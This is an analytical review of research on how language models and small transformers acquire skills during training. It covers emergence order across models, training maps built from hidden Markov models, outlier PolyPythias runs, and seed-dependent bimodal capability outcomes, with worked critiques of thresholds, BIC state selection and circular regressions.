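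### The Implicit Curriculum study

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models learn skills in the same order even when trained on different data. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis also predicts that a model learns a combined skill no earlier than the skills it combines.

The study used 91 tasks, each with a clear right answer. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. The 38 composite tasks combine simple ones. For example, a model may have to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both producing the "-ing" form and writing in uppercase.

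The models have between 410 million and 13 billion weights and come from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. The description of the method lists nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but the main results include a tenth, Pythia-2.8B, which makes 45. An appendix comparing different criteria uses the original nine models and between 93 and 107 tasks per pair, more than the 91 the paper describes, so its averages do not come from exactly the same comparison as the main result.

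For the main result, a task counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy on it exceeds 80%. Across the 45 pairs, the rank correlation of emergence times averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early. Changing between upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms and then translation. Most of the harder and composite tasks came last.

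The timing is coarse because Liu and colleagues sampled only about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart by their account. Induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a period that would fit between two checkpoints. With 91 tasks and so few checkpoints, many tasks must share an emergence time. Some tasks also have only 5 to 20 questions, so a single answer can move a model across the threshold.

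Tasks that models never learn also increase the correlation, because Liu and colleagues put them all in last place. Twelve of the composite tasks require spelling the answer backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If two models fail at the same 12 of 91 tasks and learn the other 79 in unrelated orders, the expected correlation is still 0.34. With 20 shared failures, it is 0.52. The observed correlation of 0.81 is well above both figures, but it is partly due to models failing at the same tasks.

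The same rule affects the comparison between composite tasks and their parts, because a composite task that never emerges counts as no earlier than its parts. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 cases before both. There are only 38 composite tasks, so some must appear in more than one case. The 71% includes cases in which the model never learned the combination.

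All three cases in which models learned a composite task before both of its parts involve giving the first letter of a word or text. The simple version of that task uses whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words. A composite task can therefore be easier than one of its supposed parts. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks and may not match how a model solves them.

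They also predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, using the similarity between the tasks' vectors. A task's vector was the average of the model's internal vectors at the end of prompts it had answered correctly. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This measure ignores differences in height, so a prediction can score well and still be far off. For Pythia-410M, the predicted accuracy was wrong by 19.5 percentage points on average. The test also compares tasks within one model, so it doesn't directly show that different models share an order.

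### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. With thresholds relative to each model's best score on a task, the correlations are much lower:

| Criterion | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| Accuracy of 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
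| 50% of the model's best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

A fixed threshold mixes how hard a task is with when a model learns it. Suppose two models both end with an accuracy of 100% on task A and 60% on task B. On each task, accuracy rises from zero in a straight line over 100 billion tokens. Model 1 starts to improve on A immediately and on B 20 billion tokens later, and model 2 does the opposite. The tasks then emerge at these times, in billions of tokens:

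| Model and criterion | Task A | Task B | Emerges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, accuracy of 50% | 50 | 103 | A |
| Model 2, accuracy of 50% | 70 | 83 | A |
| Model 1, half of best score | 50 | 70 | A |
| Model 2, half of best score | 70 | 50 | B |

The models learn the two tasks in opposite orders, but the fixed threshold puts task A first in both because task B has to complete five-sixths of its rise to reach 50%, while A needs only half. If many tasks differ this much in difficulty and the same ones are hard for all models, a fixed threshold gives a high correlation between the models' orders even if the rises follow no common order.

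Relative thresholds have the opposite fault, because they can count a skill as learned when the model still gets almost every answer wrong. A model that never gets more than 4% of answers right reaches half its best score at 2%. Liu and colleagues say this probably explains the low correlations. But switching from a fixed to a relative threshold also lowers the correlation between models of similar size. For the 7-billion-weight models of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, it is 0.961 with the stricter fixed threshold and 0.773 with the corresponding relative one. A difference in strength between models is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

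The fixed threshold shows when a task becomes usable, and models largely agree on the order in which tasks reach it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the circuit for a task may form at this point, but they did not look for the circuits. Models agree much less on the order given by the relative threshold, which shows when most of the improvement happens. Comparing only tasks on which all models finish with nearly the same accuracy would remove most of the conflict between the two orderings.

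These comparisons don't directly test the effect of the random seed, because the models also differ in size, data and architecture, and each is a single run. If two models disagree, any of these differences could be responsible. Agreement is more informative because it occurs despite all the differences, including the random ones. The three Pythia models in the appendix trained on the same data in the same order, and their correlations at half of the best score are 0.75 to 0.87, well above the average for all pairs. At 80% of the best score, their correlations drop to between 0.52 and 0.72. Even when models learn skills in the same order, a few runs cannot show how often another run would depart from it.

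### Stable overall, variable in detail

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured when a model learns single tokens, whose abrupt improvements can add up to a smooth total loss. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ(1 − σ(λ(t − τ)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its sharpness. The learning time τ is the point where half the drop has happened. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned tokens from books, papers and general web text earlier, on average, than tokens from code. It also learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that needed a long one.

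Wang and colleagues show that the loss on selected tokens fell at similar times in three runs with different seeds. Their conclusion that learning order is "globally stable but locally variable" comes from a different experiment, in which two small transformers learned arithmetic modulo 23. One transformer trained on expressions spread evenly across ten levels of length, and the other trained mostly on short expressions. The researchers tested both on the same 10,000 new expressions and kept the 5,955 whose learning time they could determine in both runs. For each expression, they counted how many of the others each transformer had learned earlier. The correlation between the two counts was 0.87, and the counts differed more for expressions learned late.

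This comparison largely avoids the problem with thresholds. Before a network learns an expression, its loss on that expression is close to what guessing would give, and afterwards it is close to zero. Nearly all the drops in loss are about the same size, so fixed and relative thresholds would put the expressions in nearly the same order.

The correlation is weak evidence about the order in which networks learn individual expressions of equal difficulty. Suppose there were only five equally common lengths, and networks always learned shorter expressions first but followed a random order within each length. The correlation would be 0.96, higher than the one observed. A general tendency to learn shorter expressions first could therefore explain the observed correlation, even without a stable order among expressions of the same length. Since the two runs differed in their training data, the experiment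 also does not measure how much changing the seed alone would alter the order.

### Changing the data on purpose

Random shuffling keeps the mix of texts roughly constant throughout training, whereas sorting the data changes which texts a model sees early and late. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion weights on sorted data. They cut the Pile into sequences of 2,048 tokens and sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. At 1 billion weights, they compared only the verb-variety order with a random order.

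A training map is a diagram of hidden states inferred from statistics of a model's weights. On this map, the smallest models went through the same five states in the same sequence under all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each. Sorting by frequency lengthened the time spent in the second state, while the other two sorted orders lengthened the time spent in the third.

This is weaker evidence for a shared order of skills than it may appear. Elgaar and Amiri fitted one map to all the runs together, using 14 statistics of the weights, and did not compare when individual skills emerged. Two models could learn, say, plurals and questions in opposite orders without changing which of five broad states they were in.

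It does report the models' final performance. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average across models of up to 410 million weights, though the largest model did not benefit. Sorting by frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Most grammatical skills changed little.

The cause of these differences is unclear, because sorting also changed when the models saw text from each source. The frequency order started with rare words, and so with a lot of code from GitHub, and left much of the general web text until late. The models may have responded to the shift from code to prose rather than to word frequency itself. The direction of sorting also mattered, since a small model lost most of its advantage in accuracy when Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order.

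Wang and colleagues changed the data partway through training to find out which examples a network could learn from at that point. In the arithmetic task, they divided the examples into 100 groups by when the network learned them in an earlier run of 400,000 steps. They then resumed that run from several checkpoints, each time giving one group a larger share of the data for the next 10,000 steps. Groups 25 to 30 helped most from step 100,000, groups 50 to 60 from step 200,000, and groups 70 to 90 from step 300,000. Groups learned much earlier or later than the checkpoint helped little and sometimes slowed learning.

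The researchers also assigned wrong answers to some expressions that the earlier run had not learned even by step 400,000. These made up 5% of the data, but the loss on test expressions changed almost as it had before, so the correct answers had apparently made little difference to what the network learned over those 10,000 steps. On this task, extra data could speed up learning that was already about to happen, but examples from much later in the order had little effect when the network saw them early.

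## Runs that take different routes

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed training maps, which Elgaar and Amiri later used, to compare runs that differ only in their seeds. All the runs went through the same states in the same order on some tasks, but on others, some runs went through extra states and took longer to learn.

### From weights to a map

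Even a small network has too many weights for a statistical model to handle directly, so Hu and colleagues first reduce each checkpoint to 14 numbers:

| What they describe | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | L1 norm (sum of the absolute values), L2 norm (square root of the sum of the squares), ratio of the two |
| Distribution of the weights | Mean, median, variance |
| Distribution of the biases (constants added to the units' inputs) | Mean, median, variance |
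| Weight matrices | Trace (sum of the diagonal), largest singular value, ratio of the two, mean and variance of the singular values |

None of these depends on the task, so the same list works for a transformer that adds and for an image classifier.

The statistics have very different scales. The next step is therefore to standardise each one within each run:

standardised value = (value − mean over the run) / standard deviation over the run

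A standardised L2 norm of −1 is one standard deviation below that run's mean. For long runs, the mean and standard deviation come from the first 1,000 checkpoints.

Hu and colleagues then fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) to the standardised series from many runs. In an HMM, a run is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own averages for the 14 statistics and its own pattern of scatter around them. Between checkpoints, the run stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The fitting procedure looks for the averages, scatter and probabilities that make the observed series most likely. The fitted model then assigns a state to every checkpoint. Because the model includes the probability of changing state, a single odd checkpoint usually gets the same state as its neighbours.

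The researcher has to choose the number of states. More states nearly always fit better, so Hu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises additional parameters:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters in the HMM, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. They fit the HMM to 80% of the runs and choose the number of states that gives the lowest BIC on the remaining 20%.

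The map has a circle for each state and an arrow for each transition that at least one run makes. Each arrow is labelled with the three statistics that matter most for recognising the new state, and how much the average of each differs between the old state and the new one.

### Detour states

To find out whether the route matters, Hu and colleagues calculate the share of each run's checkpoints in each state, then use linear regression to predict the run's convergence time from these shares. Convergence time is the run's point of emergence, with a threshold slightly below the best accuracy that networks reach on the task. The threshold for modular addition is 90%.

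A state is a detour state if it meets two conditions:

1. Some runs converge without visiting it.
2. Its coefficient in the regression is positive, so runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later.

Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting the coefficients only if the regression is statistically significant. They also say the regression does not forecast convergence, since it uses the whole run.

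### Forks and straight lines

They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of four tasks. The first task was addition modulo 113, using the one-layer transformer in which Nanda and colleagues had found memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The map has six states. All runs start in state 1, where they memorise the training pairs, and reach a low loss on new pairs in state 3. Some go directly from 1 to 3, while others pass through detour states, either state 2 alone or state 5 and then state 2. Of the three runs featured in the paper, the one with the shortest route generalised first and the one with the longest route generalised last. Some runs were thousands of epochs ahead of others.

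The L2 norm falls on all three routes out of state 1, by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, 0.59 on the route to state 2 and 2.08 on the route to state 5. Hu and colleagues conclude that generalisation is quickest when the drop in the norm is "just-right". This agrees with *Omnigrok*, in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced and removed grokking by controlling the size of the weights.

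The second task was sparse parity with 40 positions, three of them relevant, and a fixed set of 1,000 training examples. Here, too, the runs diverge early. Fast runs go directly from state 2 to state 5 as their L2 norm falls, while slow runs first enter state 0 as their L2 norm rises.

The other two tasks were classifying images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In both tasks, all 40 runs went through the same states in the same order and differed only slightly in how long they spent in each. The norms of the weights rose at every transition.

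### Changing the training setup

Hu and colleagues tested whether artificial tasks have several routes and image tasks have one. They kept the tasks the same and changed how the networks were built and trained.

For modular addition, they added layer normalisation, which Nanda and colleagues had left out. It rescales the values inside the network for each input to a standard mean and spread. They also reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 256. (A figure caption mentions a lower learning rate instead, but the list of settings gives the batch size.) The networks converged about 30 times faster, at similar times for all seeds, and the map became a straight line with three states.

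For CIFAR-100, they instead removed two features that make training easier. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages over the batch, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output so that signals can bypass the layer. The map now forked at the first state. Twenty-nine runs took the transition to state 2 at some point, and they converged in 3,530 steps on average. Twelve took the transition to state 1 and needed 7,260 steps on average, with a much larger spread. At least one run took both transitions.

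To compare the setups, Hu and colleagues calculate how dissimilar the runs are. For each pair of runs, they measure how much of one run's time would have to move between states, and how far, to match how the other run divides its time. They then average over all pairs.

| Setup | States | Map | Dissimilarity | Variance in convergence time explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | Forks | 0.496 | 0.977 |
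| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | Line | 0.038 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | Line | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Forks | 0.806 | 0.905 |
| Sparse parity | 6 | Forks | 0.183 | 0.961 |
| MNIST | 6 | Line | 0.063 | 0.049 |

The same task can therefore produce one route or several, depending on the setup. The exact dissimilarities matter less, because they depend on the chosen distance between states and each comes from a separately fitted HMM, in one case with half as many states. They also mix routes with timing, since two runs on the same route differ if one moves along it faster. But the convergence times, which do not depend on the HMM, also became more uniform in one experiment and more varied in the other.

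Each experiment changed two things at once, so it is unclear which change removed or created the forks. If the 30-fold speedup was measured in epochs, the smaller batches could also explain a good part of it, because they give more updates per epoch. With 3,831 training pairs, a batch size of 2,048 gives two updates per epoch and a batch size of 256 gives fifteen.

*Omnigrok* and these experiments change the conditions for the whole run, so they don't directly test whether a detour state causes the delay. A direct test would move a run out of the detour state after it had entered. Some property of the starting weights might cause a run both to enter state 5 and to generalise late.

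*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives evidence from language models that the setup matters. It compares transformers that apply layer normalisation before each attention or feed-forward block with transformers that apply it afterwards, using the same three seeds for both. With normalisation first, the losses early in training were 4.503, 4.510 and 4.513. With normalisation afterwards, one seed reached 4.98 and the other two stayed near 7.67, with attention spread almost evenly over all tokens. Three seeds are few, and the two stuck runs might have recovered with more training, but the difference between the designs is far larger than the spread among the three runs with normalisation first.

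### The PolyPythias maps

Van der Wal and colleagues made training maps for all fifty PolyPythias runs, using the same kind of statistics but standardising them across seeds. They used five states for every model size so that the sizes could be compared. Five was close to the best number by BIC at each size.

Forty-eight of the runs gave straight lines. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, which were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss during training). No other run had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on any of four benchmarks, but each of these two did on at least one.

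In PolyPythias, a "fork" is a return to an earlier state, whereas in the modular addition maps it is a point where runs take different ways forward. The two outlier runs in PolyPythias entered state 2 too early and never made the usual transition to state 3. They went to state 4 instead, as the variance of the singular values increased. That variance then fell sharply, the runs went back to state 0, and their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues compare this to "representation degeneration", which other researchers have described in small language models.

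The transitions happened at these steps on average, leaving out the two outliers:

| Model size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

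At the four smaller sizes, the seeds agree closely, with a spread of at most 3,500 steps for any transition. At 410 million weights, the spread for each of the first three transitions is more than 20,000 steps, even without the outliers. Nobody has explained this. (One passage in the paper places the second and third transitions before step 10,000, which contradicts these figures.)

Induction heads form between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, and most of the transitions come long after that. Only one checkpoint falls in that period, so the HMM could hardly have represented this change with its own state. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest using these runs to look for links between states and circuits, but warn that the early transitions may be too similar across seeds to reveal any.

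Training can also go badly and still produce a straight map. At every size except 410 million, accuracy on the benchmarks fell somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, yet all those maps are straight. In their own randomly ordered runs of up to 160 million weights, Elgaar and Amiri found a late deterioration in which the singular values of the output layer suddenly became concentrated in a few directions. Such a decline doesn't produce a fork, because all the runs of a given size share it.

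Runs that share a map can still acquire different abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds each, and finds that some capabilities appear abruptly and at random as the models learn particular attention patterns. A change in a few attention heads may barely affect statistics averaged over the whole network.

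Runs can also take different routes without any visible difference in the loss. Hu and colleagues found this when they mapped the five MultiBERTs runs that have intermediate checkpoints. The average weight moved one way in two runs and the other way in three, before all five ended at about 0.000037. Standardising a statistic makes its tiny changes as prominent as large ones, so the routes may differ in something that hardly affects the network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues point out that the MultiBERTs models differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks, but they did not test whether the two routes explain this.

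### What the outlier runs can and cannot tell

Evidence independent of the maps also suggests that seeds 3 and 4 are unusual. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures how much finished models differ in the probabilities they assign to text. Among nine of the 410-million-weight runs, seeds 3 and 4 differed greatly from all the others.

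On the maps, both outliers left the usual route long before their benchmark scores fell, which suggests that the weights might give early warning of a bad run. So far, nobody has managed to use them that way. When van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. By then, 84% of the training is over, so stopping a bad run would save little. The maps also depend on an HMM that researchers fitted to all the checkpoints, including those after the departures.

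The cause of the spikes is unknown. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one possible mechanism in a network with two weights. Near the floor of a valley in the loss, where the loss is ½cx² at distance x from the floor, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x(1 − ηc)

If the curvature c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the valley floor than before, so the loss rises. The weights may then move to a flatter part of the valley. With η = 0.95, the limit is 2.11. In the paper's example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then settles where the curvature is 2.01.

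It is an open question whether spikes in large runs arise this way. The mechanism would fit Hu and colleagues' conjecture that grokking results from a steeply curved loss surface, since researchers have linked both normalisation and smaller batches to smoother surfaces. It would also explain why two of ten seeds could run into trouble under identical settings, if only those two reached a part of the surface too steep for the learning rate.

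The starting weights or the data could have caused the two outliers. The PolyPythias release includes six additional runs that vary only the starting weights or only the data, but these models have 160 million weights, a size at which no outliers occurred. Outliers are also easy to miss, since a researcher who picked three of the ten seeds at random would have a 47% chance of getting neither.

### States in a smooth drift

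An HMM has to assign every checkpoint to one of a few states, so it divides even a steady change into pieces. Suppose a single statistic rises in a straight line over a run of 1,000 checkpoints. Cutting the line into five equal pieces reduces the scatter around each state's average to a fifth of its one-state value, which raises the log-likelihood by about 1,000 × ln 5, or 1,600. The five-state model has 32 more parameters, but the BIC penalty for them is equivalent to only about 110 in log-likelihood. BIC therefore strongly favours five states even though the run contained no sudden change.

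Similarly, Hu and colleagues describe training on CIFAR-100 as smooth, but its map has five states. When they fitted HMMs to the L2 norm alone, which rises steadily in both image tasks, BIC selected 10 states for CIFAR-100 and 11 for MNIST. They present this as a reason to use all 14 statistics, because a map with fewer states is easier to interpret. But the full model may have fewer states partly because BIC penalizes parameters, and each state in that model needs many more of them. The number of states thus depends on which statistics the researcher includes, as well as on the run.

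The PolyPythias transitions also look partly like an even division of training. After a short first state, the other four states of the 14-million-weight model last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, which is what one would expect from fitting a five-state HMM to a slow drift. The states of the larger models are less even, so their boundaries may reflect real changes.

Forks are better evidence than states, because a drift common to all runs would take them through the same states. But differences in timing alone could produce a fork when each run is standardised separately. Suppose the L2 norm falls abruptly from 10 to 2 in two runs, after 20% of the checkpoints in one and 60% in the other. The standardised norm falls from 2.0 to −0.5 in the first run and from 0.8 to −1.2 in the second. The HMM could put these runs in different states even though their weights had the same norms before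 and after the drop.

This matters for the "just-right" drop in modular addition, which Hu and colleagues measured in each run's own standard deviations. Standardising each run separately could also help explain why forks disappear when all runs converge at about the same time. Standardising all 40 runs on a common scale would show how much of the fork remains. This objection applies less to the PolyPythias outliers, because van der Wal and colleagues standardised across seeds.

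*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how sensitive a small model's attention heads are to individual tokens, without fitting an HMM. The model developed in much the same way across four seeds, with small differences in when the stages began and ended. Training maps are therefore not the only evidence that a language model can follow nearly the same route with different seeds.

### Regression on the time spent in each state

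The high R² values for modular addition, sparse parity and destabilised CIFAR-100 are partly circular. Suppose every run has 1,000 checkpoints, stays in state A until it generalises and then moves to state B. A run that generalises at checkpoint 300 spends 30% of its time in A, and one that generalises at checkpoint 600 spends 60%. The regression would predict convergence time perfectly even if neither state slowed the run down, because the share of time in A is just the convergence time divided by 1,000. The stabilised modular addition runs suggest that this happens in practice. They have no forks or detour states, yet the time they spend in each state still explains about half of the variance in convergence time.

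The second condition for a detour state has a further problem, because the sign of a coefficient depends on where the regression sets its zero. The shares of time always add up to one, so adding the same amount to every coefficient shifts all the predictions equally, and only the differences between coefficients have a fixed meaning. In destabilised CIFAR-100, all five coefficients are positive, but the detour state has a coefficient of 1.20, compared with 0.28 for the state on the fast route, so it does go with slower convergence. In sparse parity, however, the detour state's coefficient is 0.77, lower than the 1.13 for state 5, which fast runs enter directly, so the label "detour" is much less secure there.

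Van der Wal and colleagues predicted final accuracy instead of convergence time, which avoids the circularity, but they had only ten runs for each model size. For each size, they fitted a regression using the number of checkpoints in each of the five states. These counts always add up to the same total, so only four of them can vary freely. Four columns of random numbers would explain 4/9 of the variance in ten results on average, an R² of 0.44. The actual values were 0.75, 0.64, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.99, from the smallest size to the largest. Van der Wal and colleagues regard only the last as predictive.

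Even the 0.99 comes almost entirely from the two outliers, seeds 3 and 4, which had already stood out by their loss spikes. The paper lists ten numbers as regression coefficients, one for each seed, but a regression on five states has at most five slopes. The numbers add up to zero, as standardised scores would, so they are probably the regression's predicted scores. Seed 4 has −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57, and the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the variation, and differences among the eight normal runs account for less than 1%.

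In another test, van der Wal and colleagues used HMMs fitted to smaller models to assign states to the 410-million-weight runs. For three of the four smaller sizes, the resulting states again separated the outliers, with an R² of 0.96 or 0.97. This is better evidence that the outliers' weights were unusual, since these HMMs had never been fitted to the outlier runs. The HMM from the smallest model did poorly, with an R² of 0.18. But in every case, the regression was still fitted to the same ten final scores it was supposed to predict.

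### Null models and held-out runs

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, shows one way to test an HMM against simpler explanations. Guan divides Reddit posts and Yelp reviews into successive periods, trains separate classifiers on each period with ten seeds, and fits an HMM to the series of trained weights rather than to a single training run. If the states are meaningful, a classifier should do better on data from other periods in its own state than on data from periods in different states.

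Grouping periods by HMM state gave an advantage of 0.1092 on the Reddit data and 0.0184 on the Yelp data, measured in F1, an accuracy score that gives all categories equal weight. Guan then cut each series into the same number of blocks of nearly equal length, without looking at the weights. This gave advantages of 0.1041 and 0.0167, or 95% and 91% of the HMM's. The difference was statistically significant, so the HMM placed the boundaries somewhat better, but most of the advantage came from grouping neighbouring periods together. When Guan compared only periods that were equally far apart in time, a smaller advantage remained, and it was larger than in random reassignments of the same-state labels.

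For training maps, the corresponding null model would be an artificial run whose statistics drift smoothly, with the same speed and noise as a real run. If an HMM divided the artificial run into about as many states as the real one, the number of states would not be evidence of stages. To test whether forks reflect different routes, one could generate artificial runs that follow the same route and differ only in speed. Any forks on their map would come from timing and standardisation.

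Held-out runs could test whether a run's route helps predict when it will converge. A researcher could fit the HMM and the regression to 30 of the 40 modular addition runs, using only checkpoints from before any run had generalised, and predict the convergence times of the other ten. With this cutoff, the share of time a run spends in each state would no longer reveal when it converged. If the predictions were better than ones based on the L2 norm at the last of these checkpoints, the states would provide information beyond that single measurement. Ten runs are too few for such a test on the PolyPythias outliers, because leaving out seed 4 would leave only one unusual run to fit.

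## When a run acquires a capability, and whether it does

PolyPythias has ten runs at each model size, enough to notice an unusual run but too few to measure how often runs acquire a capability. If half of all runs succeed, a set of ten will contain two to eight successes about 98% of the time. In a set of 200, the share of successes would fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

### Two clusters of results

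Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. In the addition task, the network writes out the sum of two numbers, last digit first. It trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40 digits. In the counting task, it gets two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. The training sequences have up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences have 60. An answer is correct only if every token is correct.

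All the networks trained until they converged on the shorter inputs. On the longer ones, their accuracies at many sizes fell into two clusters, one of runs that could still do the task and one of runs that mostly failed.

This changes how one should read a scaling curve, which usually shows a single run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues drew such curves for each seed and scored them with two measures from earlier work:

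breakthroughness = total rise / median step between neighbouring sizes

linearity = total rise / root-mean-square step between neighbouring sizes

If the accuracies at four network sizes are 5, 10, 15 and 90%, the breakthroughness is 17 and the linearity is 2. If they are 5, 33, 62 and 90%, both are about 3. On the counting task, some seeds gave a curve with one large jump and others gave nearly a straight line, although the data and training settings were the same. This isn't due to a special property of the seeds, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each point on a curve is therefore a new draw from that size's distribution.

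### Success rates of 30, 50 and 70%

Suppose a successful run always ends at 90% accuracy and a failed one at 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over three sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | Most common accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 5% and 90% equally | 47.5% |
| Large | 70% | 90% | 64.5% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step. But someone who trains one network per size has a 49% chance of seeing accuracy jump once from 5% to 90% and stay there, a 21% chance of seeing no change, and a 30% chance of seeing accuracy fall at some point as the networks get larger. Training three networks per size and reporting the median raises the chance of seeing a misleading single jump to 61%, because the median follows the majority.

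In the addition experiments, the most common accuracy among runs jumped at a certain width or depth. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs, except between two and three layers. The experiments tested only seven widths and eight depths, so the share could still rise steeply between two neighbouring sizes.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained language models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per setting. The example questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, but other sentences in the training data could favour the correct rule. When such sentences made up 10% of the mix, average accuracy on the test sentences jumped from near zero to about 80%. The individual runs still formed two groups, so the chance of success had changed greatly between neighbouring mixes.

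Larger models were not always more consistent on this task. With 90% of the helpful sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%. The small models apparently applied neither rule consistently, and the larger ones usually settled on one of the two.

A falling success rate can also make a capability seem to get worse with size. When the researchers widened four-layer networks on the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose. Among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, accuracy kept improving as width increased, so the average dipped because fewer runs reached that level.

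### The smallest size that can succeed

Although success rates mostly changed gradually, the second cluster appeared suddenly. Zhao and colleagues compared the distribution of accuracies at each size with the distribution at the largest size, measuring how far the results would have to move to turn one into the other. For addition, this distance dropped sharply at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. They infer that these are the smallest networks of each kind that can learn to generalise to longer numbers. (An appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the most clearly bimodal results, which doesn't fit well with a boundary at three layers.)

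The most common result jumped only at sizes larger than these, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably conclude that the task needs a larger network than it does.

On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width failed at length 60, although all were nearly perfect at length 30. This suggests a limit on what one layer can do, but failures alone can't prove it. If all 250 runs of a configuration fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and a different learning rate or a longer run might raise that rate. "Minimum capacity" therefore means the smallest size at which success was common enough to see with this training procedure.

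### The worst token in each answer

Exact-match scoring could create two clusters by itself, because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second score that has no threshold:

error = average over test sequences of [largest loss on any token in the sequence]

They calculate each token's loss given the correct tokens before it, so a mistake on one token does not affect the losses on later tokens. If the model's probabilities change slightly, the largest loss changes only slightly, even when a different token becomes the one with the largest loss.

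The usual average loss would hide many failures. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, 39 with a loss of 0.01 and one with a loss of 5. The average is about 0.13, the same as for an answer in which every token has a loss of 0.13. A model that always picks the most probable token gets the first answer wrong, because one correct token has a probability below 1%, but gets the second right, because each correct token has a probability of about 88%. The largest loss on any token does distinguish the two answers, since it is 5 in the first and 0.13 in the second.

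With this score, the addition results still formed two clusters at the sizes where the accuracies did, so the clustering on addition is not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. The counting results were less clear. About a quarter of the runs failed in two-layer counting networks, and these formed a wide bump in the tail of the distribution instead of a compact second cluster.

### Multiple-choice questions

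Training a large language model 80 times from scratch would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took trained Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output head (which turns the final vectors into token probabilities), and trained each whole model further. The data mixed news text with training questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

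They repeated this with 80 reinitialisations of the model with half a billion weights for each mix:

| MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

At 10%, the loss on the questions was also bimodal. The researchers checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. The gap was larger than expected from a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). At 5%, the low-scoring runs also formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. By contrast, the ordinary language-modelling loss had one smooth peak across the 80 runs.

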